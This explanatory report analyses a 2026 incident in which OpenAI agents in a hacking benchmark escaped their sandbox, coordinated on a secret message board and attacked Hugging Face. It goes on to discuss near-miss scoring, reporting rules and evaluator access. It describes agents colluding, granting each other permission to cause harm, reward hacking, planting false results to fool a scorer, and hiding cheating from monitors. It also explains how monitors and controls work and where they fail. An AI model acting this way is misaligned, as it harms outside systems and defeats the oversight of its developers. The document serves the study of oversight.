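The responders on 27 June correctly identified what the agents were doing. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff then let the run continue. They may have done so because the agents were taking a hacking test, where scanning a network is normal. But the responders' finding should have ruled out the scanning as a normal part of the test, because the network belonged to OpenAI and was not part of the exercise. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), omits this alert.

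On 5 July, responders treated the problem mainly as a break-in through a software flaw. They fixed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect. But IM1 had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet route existed, and its agents now looked for both. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight an agent reached a public website. Within another day, agents had set up a new board by a different method.

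The leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were cooperating, although the internal team had seen the board in late May and the responders on 27 June had described it. Someone who knew only about the server might reasonably have thought that blocking the flaw was enough, but agents from separate runs had been sharing methods for weeks, which was reason to expect them to try again.

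OpenAI already had monitors reading agents' chains of thought during many training runs and most internal coding, but it didn't run them on these tests. The hacking filters had to be off because they would have blocked the work the tests were meant to measure. A monitor, though, can alert people without blocking anything, so OpenAI could have run one and still measured the models' full ability.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote about the attack in plain terms. But OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the current system would have raised. Tens of thousands of agents were running, so if the system had wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, staff would have had hundreds of false alarms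 to sort through.

Training had also made the behaviour more likely. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness that let it read the original, copied the answer and received a high reward. Another agent had to set a particular time on a post on a practice social media site, which offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and was rewarded for that too. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but it has too many tasks to ensure that every one has a legitimate solution. In one of the training runs that contributed to IM1, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

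ExploitGym gave the agents the same kind of problem. Before the incident, its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. If they are right, models must have produced correct answers to at least 71 tasks in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. An unexpectedly high score could therefore have been a warning sign if someone had compared it with the creators' estimate.

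### Why the agents joined in

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

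The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their records to see how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, hoping that material on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

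Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason given for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
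| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, because many agents wanted both, but they suggest different fixes. Removing published answers from the internet would do little about agents that wanted to understand the scorer.

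The agents usually recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Agents rarely refused, though one wrote that what it saw on the board was "clearly unethical" and took no part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

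Agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Some deliberately ended their runs so others could learn what happened when the scorer started. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed cooperation. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed most of this, because the agents' behaviour depended on messages from each other.

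At least 7 percent of the agents' records contained false results that the agents had planted. The ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious experiments. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that their target was the automated scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false results, unless OpenAI means that agents never managed to edit the logs afterwards. Wijk and colleagues also found no sign of such edits.

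Two thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any task, but none of this shows that the agents were seeking power for its own sake. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the independent investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The investigators received only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. Their scope excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were, and how training had produced the behaviour. So the account of the missed signs in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI, although outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike,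 helped validate its key findings.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They couldn't run IM1 themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The counts of agents' reasons are therefore less precise than they appear.

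OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how many passages of raw reasoning the report could quote. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the analysis. The investigators also acknowledge that they thought about how their wording might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

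### Were the models related?

The long-running model and IM1 were probably different models. OpenAI had announced the long-running model's mathematical result by about 20 May, whereas IM1 came out of training runs that began in May and June. OpenAI also describes the long-running model as general-purpose and IM1 as a research prototype that only a few staff used. The accounts of the two cases neither link the models nor rule out a common base.

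The behaviour was not confined to one faulty prototype. IM1 accounted for about 95 percent of the activity that Wijk and colleagues studied, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent. A third model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different post-training, took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

Even if the long-running model and IM1 were unrelated, the first case was a relevant warning because OpenAI had trained both models for persistence. By the time the long-running model returned to use, several weeks before 20 July and probably before the 7 July tests began, OpenAI knew that a persistent model would spend an hour looking for a way out of a sandbox. The staff running those tests may not have known this.

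### Which signs were good enough to act on

The next table applies the three tests of a sign to each entry and adds what people could have known at the time.

| Sign | Informative? | Early enough? | Was there a workable response? | Knowable then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May, failed attempt to reach the internet | Slightly, since it was one agent with an impossible task | Yes | Repair the task and check the server | Only by reading the transcript |
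| 12–13 May, notes between agents | Moderately | Yes | Separate the agents | Only by reading transcripts or the server's files |
| Late May, board and internet access | Highly, because isolation had failed | Yes for July, no for the misuse of accounts in May | Stop the run and close both routes | Yes, a team saw them |
| 27 June, network scanning | Highly | Yes | Stop the run | Yes, responders understood it |
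| 5 July, server takeover | Highly | Yes, with six days left | Keep the tests paused until staff understood the agents' behaviour | The takeover, yes; the cooperation, only by asking those who had seen it |
| 8 July, return of the board | Very highly, because it followed a repair | Yes, if someone was watching | Stop the run | Only with a monitor |
| 10 July, stolen credentials | Very highly, because they identified the target | Barely | Stop the run and warn Hugging Face | Only with a monitor |
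| 16 July, Hugging Face's disclosure | Slightly, since many attackers were possible | Too late for Hugging Face, but three days before the takeover of OpenAI's cluster | Compare evidence with Hugging Face | The breach, yes; OpenAI's role, not from the disclosure alone |
| 19 July, unusual use of credentials | Highly | Too late for Hugging Face | Stop the runs, as OpenAI did | Yes |
| 20 July, matching credentials | Almost conclusive | Too late | Contain the agents, as OpenAI did | Yes |

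Blaming OpenAI for missing the first two signs would be unfair. An agent may leave a note for itself as a form of memory, and nobody reading a request for a missing file on 12 May could have foreseen 700 agents attacking another company. It is less clear whether OpenAI should have noticed the rise in probing and cheating during training. OpenAI measured the rise afterwards, with monitors it had adjusted to find that behaviour, but the transcripts had existed all along.

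In late May, staff knew that agents had used the internet without permission, and on 27 June they knew that agents were using the package server to move into the network. They could have seen at the time that the sandbox no longer contained the agents, even without knowing that Hugging Face would be the victim. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The shorter account says, more accurately, that they "should have".

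The best defence of the June decision is that responders may see many false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts they had that month, but if there were hundreds, stopping a run for each one would have been impractical. However, the responders had already investigated this alert and confirmed what was happening by the time on-call staff gave their advice. Stopping one benchmark would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay, and OpenAI accepted a delay of about two days the following week.

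Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough by itself, as the July pause shows. OpenAI repaired the server, then restarted the tests with agents that had learned to look for another way out. When it paused the long-running model, however, OpenAI found out why the model had misbehaved and built tests for that behaviour before anyone could use the model again.

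## Recording near misses and acting on warnings

OpenAI's responders worked out on 27 June that agents were moving through the company's internal network. If the agents had stopped then, the episode would have been a near miss, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have heard of it. People can learn from a near miss only if someone records it and judges how close it came to disaster. Nuclear regulators have done this for decades.

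### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also studies precursors, which are events that would have damaged a reactor's core if a few more things had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how its analysts score precursors.

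When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly or loses its outside power supply, the analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the core would have been damaged, given the event and the state of the safety equipment at the time. Suppose that a plant loses outside power. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 5 percent of the time, and operators fail to restore power in time on 4 percent of occasions. If these failures are independent, the score is

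0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0001

If one generator was out for maintenance that day, the score is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.002. Both plants had a power cut and no damage, but a meltdown was 20 times as likely at the plant with one generator.

Sometimes equipment is broken for weeks but nothing happens to test it. The analysts then calculate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted:

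(rate of core damage with the fault − normal rate) × duration

If a broken generator raises the rate from 1 in 100,000 a year to 3 in 100,000 a year, and nobody fixes it for 96 days, the added probability over that period is about 5 in a million.

The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. For events such as shutdowns, the threshold is one in a million or the score of a standard serious loss of cooling at that plant, whichever is higher. The NRC calls an event with a score of one in 1,000 or more a "significant precursor" and reports it to Congress.

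The results don't always match how alarming an event looks. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant caused a shutdown and took 41 minutes to put out. It scored 6 in a million, below the plant's own threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. A power cut at South Texas that July scored 4 in a million and did count as a precursor.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes how the NRC sorted 165 event reports from 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine of those were precursors, and the NRC found a tenth through an inspection. Over ten years, the NRC identified 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others, so a simple count of near misses would have been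 a poor measure of the danger.

The longer record is similar. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had an estimated probability of core damage above one in a million, and five were above one in 100.

### The same calculation for AI

For an AI near miss, an analyst would multiply the chances that each remaining barrier fails. Take the agents that had control of OpenAI's package server on 27 June, and suppose that serious harm required four more things to happen:

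| What still had to happen | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Staff let the run continue | 0.3 |
| The agents get onto the internet | 0.3 |
| They break into a system where they could do serious damage | 0.1 |
| Nobody stops them before they do the damage | 0.1 |

The product is 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. But if each guess could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from one in 90,000 to one in 14. On the nuclear scale, that range runs from a fairly ordinary precursor to one of the worst events on record.

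Better guesses would need information that AI developers mostly don't have or don't publish. The NRC is trying to prevent core damage, which has an engineering definition. "Serious harm" from an AI agent could mean a stolen database or a failed power grid, and each would need its own calculation. The NRC also has a model of each plant that shows which combinations of failures lead to core damage, but no comparable public model exists for an AI company's sandboxes, credentials and monitors.

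An analyst would also need to know how often safeguards fail. Staff at a nuclear plant can test a generator repeatedly, and developers could do something similar with monitors by running a fixed set of simulated attacks and counting how many get through. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's publications, includes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that the monitors can fail, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

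The hardest difference to deal with is that AI agents can look for another way out, as OpenAI's did after the company repaired the server on 5 July, while a broken generator doesn't look for another way to cause a meltdown. Agents can also learn from the failure of one barrier how to get past the next, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent may give a result that is much too low. A new model may also behave differently from the one that produced last year's failure rates.

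Investigators could already use a rougher measure. After each event, they could list the barriers that were still working and note whether any depended on luck. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, described a suitable case to the US Senate (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system had directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Other utilities could check their own passwords the same day, without having to estimate any probabilities.

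METR rates incidents on two scales, overreach and concealment, which describe only the agent's behaviour. A record of near misses also needs to include how close each incident came to causing harm, because an openly reckless agent might come much closer to disaster than a devious one in a well-sealed sandbox.

### Logging incidents and finding their causes

METR's May risk assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In July, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR thinks an investigation should establish.

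After an incident, investigators should find out which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, and whether the agents deceived anyone or colluded. They should also find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because the outcome of a near miss may be a poor guide to how far the agents were prepared to go.

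METR also wants to know whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause. To find out, outside researchers would have to run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough method is an ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

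Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less than this. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model, so even its own researchers couldn't experiment on it. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it makes the cause harder to find.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends collecting records of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and advised developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

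Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have been observed to do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He said that people often cannot supervise agents in detail because the agents do too much too fast, so companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Painter also urged companies and the federal government to publish more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour.

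These three kinds of information would fill several gaps in the near-miss calculation. Incident reports would help show how often agents get into trouble, and tests of safeguards would help show how often the next barrier fails. But companies would also have to publish how many runs they had examined, because 44 incidents in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than 44 in a hundred million.

### What developers have to report

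US nuclear operators must report many kinds of failure even if no one was hurt, but AI rules mostly require reports of actual harm. The main AI rules are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily.

| | EU code of practice | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) |
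|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Much the same as California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
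| Near misses | No separate report, but one can require an update to the model's risk report | Only if the model's deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Much the same as California |
| Internal use | Covers a model's whole life, but the underlying law applies to models placed on the EU market | Covered; large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | An incident can count before a model's release |

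The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code. But it is debatable whether the code covered the main model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, played a smaller part. The attack killed and injured nobody, and it fell far short of a catastrophe under California's law, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The agents did plant false results in their records, which could count as deception under that law if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.

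The alert of 27 June fits these rules even less well, because it involved no reportable harm and no clear deception of OpenAI's staff. None of the rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell anyone about it.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that he couldn't be sure the attack was unprecedented, because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. His description of reporting as voluntary overlooks California's law but is nearly true for events of this kind. He wants mandatory reporting of containment failures, which would cover the June alert. Such a broad requirement would produce many trivial reports, but the NRC screens out about 85 percent of the reports it receives.

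Reporting also doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts of the attack. As far as they know, everyone who has examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

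In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that these assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. They want evaluators to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate urgent findings. Under METR's October proposal, evaluators would look for the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause. They would ideally be able to use the training code and the company's simulation tools.

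Anthropic has gone further towards this than OpenAI. In October, it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

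Anthropic's other choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is more awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

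OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding from their reports simply because it is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence for it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

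Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, noting that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI. The headline goes too far, because evaluators are still useful if they can say what they were not allowed to check. But limiting which employees they can speak to could cause them to miss warning signs. For example, an evaluator could have learned of the agents' message board by talking to the internal team that saw it in May.

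Even when evaluators have full access, someone has to be able to act on what they find. On 27 June, the responders already understood the problem. An embedded evaluator who agreed with them would have changed nothing without a way to reach someone willing to stop the run.

### Why commitments to respond weaken

If-then commitments were meant to settle in advance how a company would respond to a given warning sign. They are easy to make while the sign is hypothetical. Once the sign appears, the company has to pay for the response, even though most of the harm this would prevent might fall on others.

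Suppose a pause costs a company $100 million and has a 1 percent chance of preventing $20 billion in damage. The expected benefit is $200 million, so the pause is worth it for society. If the company would have to pay for only a quarter of the damage, its own expected benefit is $50 million, and it has no financial reason to pause. Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to make developers liable for the harm their systems cause would narrow this gap. It would work less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

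Competition gives companies a further reason not to pause, since rivals may use the time to overtake them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise of this kind, that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

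Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government regulation had been slow to arrive, and that no company could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The competitive argument is sound if a pause would let a less careful developer take the lead, but every leading company can say this about the others. A promise that lapses when the race is close also offers no protection when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

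A company can also weaken a commitment without breaking it, by changing the threshold or interpreting an ambiguous result in its own favour. Outsiders could judge changes such as Anthropic's two revisions in 2026 more easily if the company published the old threshold, the new one and the result under each.

People also get used to anomalies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights, and each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. Evaluators can likewise come to see network scanning by agents in a hacking test as normal.

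### The pauses of summer 2026

Companies stopped work after the breaches. The list below is based on their own announcements, except for the shelved release, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

| Date | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations; it later also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks | OpenAI's disclosure, followed by Anthropic's search of its own records |
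| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stronger controls | OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity |
| August | OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | The need for stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face attack |
| Late September | All other training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot |
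| 28 September (reported) | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

The pause of 7 August came closest to an if-then commitment working as intended, because OpenAI acted on a possible capability before Astra had caused any known breach. Most of the others happened after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI responded much more strongly in September than in June, although the warning sign was smaller. In June, on-call staff let a single benchmark continue even though its agents were scanning the company's network. In September, OpenAI stopped most work in which its best models used tools because one agent had sent a message to a chatbot. The September escape also shows that the August pause had not solved the problem, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra between the two.

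OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. None of the pauses of 2026 had an outside body to decide when they should end. In an earlier talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter raised the need for clear emergency guidelines and the possibility that the state would have to intervene when a risk becomes imminent.

### Do warning shots work?

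Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that warning signs will save anyone. Their *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying passengers down to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted sensors to the hull and presented them as a safety measure. In 2018, its director of marine operations warned that monitoring wasn't enough, because the hull could fail in milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull, but nobody treated this as an emergency. The submersible made several more dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

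Yudkowsky and Soares argue that OceanGate's sensors were useless because the company had no theory of what a dangerous reading looked like. They think AI developers are in a worse position, since nobody knows how a model's aims will change as it becomes more capable. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that a disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, so companies can blame something other than the danger of superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, for example, people might argue for building better defensive AI faster. They also point to COVID-19, which did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

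The submersible supports only part of this argument. OceanGate could have stopped diving after the bang without a theory of carbon fibre. It had that remedy but was unwilling to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI developers to stop too, so their real claim is that nobody has a remedy that would let development continue safely.

Others expect that visible failures will change policy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Senate subcommittee, "These are our warning shots," and asked for independent evaluation throughout development. Subramanyam thought the attack could prompt legislation.

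In 1978, an independent committee recommended that the NRC analyse precursors, and the NRC set up a programme to do so after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident helped to change policy, but experts had already worked out what to do. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's own point that people have to prepare before a warning comes if they want to use it.

The response since July 2026 has been much stronger than the "collective shrug" described in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work and let in outside evaluators. Hawley opened an investigation, the Federal Trade Commission began examining the industry, and members of Congress proposed laws ranging from independent oversight to a pause on advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* and other reports. A legal group also sued OpenAI to seek an order barring the company's agents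 from accessing outside computers without permission.

Far less of this is binding. The September accord between the White House and six technology companies is voluntary. It has been described as "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed that description because companies could stop feeling bound. The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Liu reports that Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would benefit China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. In the autumn, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of an AI safety law before the November election might be remote.

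Both sides can therefore claim some support. Within weeks, visible failures changed what companies do and what politicians discuss. But most of the changes help people see or contain misbehaviour, and don't explain how to build a capable agent that won't try to get out. On that question, the record so far favours Yudkowsky and Soares. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. After the Hugging Face investigation, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt acknowledged that there were no good methods for overseeing large groups of agents that work together.

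Four months is also a short time to judge a change in policy. The record would count more clearly against them if a government imposed binding rules that applied even when a company had a competitive reason to ignore the rules. It would count in their favour if escapes kept happening and attracted less attention each time.

### Training away the symptom

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI companies of retraining a misbehaving AI until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. The danger may remain after the warning sign has mostly disappeared. They contrast this with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. Engineers traced the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

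Training a model against a warning sign can remove the sign without fixing the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed Anthropic's blackmail test after training on similar scenarios but still misbehaved in less familiar ones. When OpenAI penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, the model learned to hide its cheating.

OpenAI found training tasks that had rewarded its agents for breaking into systems, which is a plausible part of the cause of the July attack. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they say that nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of an AI. OpenAI's analysis is less complete than NASA's, because nobody has published an experiment showing that the behaviour goes away when those tasks are removed. But it gives developers a possible cause to fix, as well as the symptom.

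Developers can also reply that each failure provides a new test, as happened with the failures of OpenAI's long-running model. These tests are most useful if the developer keeps some of them out of training. Suppose a developer has 20 scenarios in which a model misbehaves 80 percent of the time. It trains the model on ten of them, and misbehaviour in those falls to 5 percent. If misbehaviour also falls to 5 percent in the ten scenarios the model has never seen, the training has probably changed how the model behaves more generally. If it falls only to 60 percent there, the training has mostly taught the model to pass the ten tests it was trained on.

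The held-out scenarios have to differ enough from the ones used in training, or the model may treat them as the same test. They also become less informative with reuse, because a developer that keeps adjusting its training until the held-out scores improve is selecting for a model that passes those scenarios, even if the model never trains on them. A model might also behave well in all 20 scenarios because it recognises them as tests.

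New tests also come only from failures that somebody notices. If retraining makes a model's misbehaviour rarer or harder to see, there will be fewer reports to turn into tests. Fewer reports could mean either that the model is safer or that the developer is missing more of its failures. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI may help to tell which is true. Apollo will assess the claims that training did not give models an incentive to work against the company and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.
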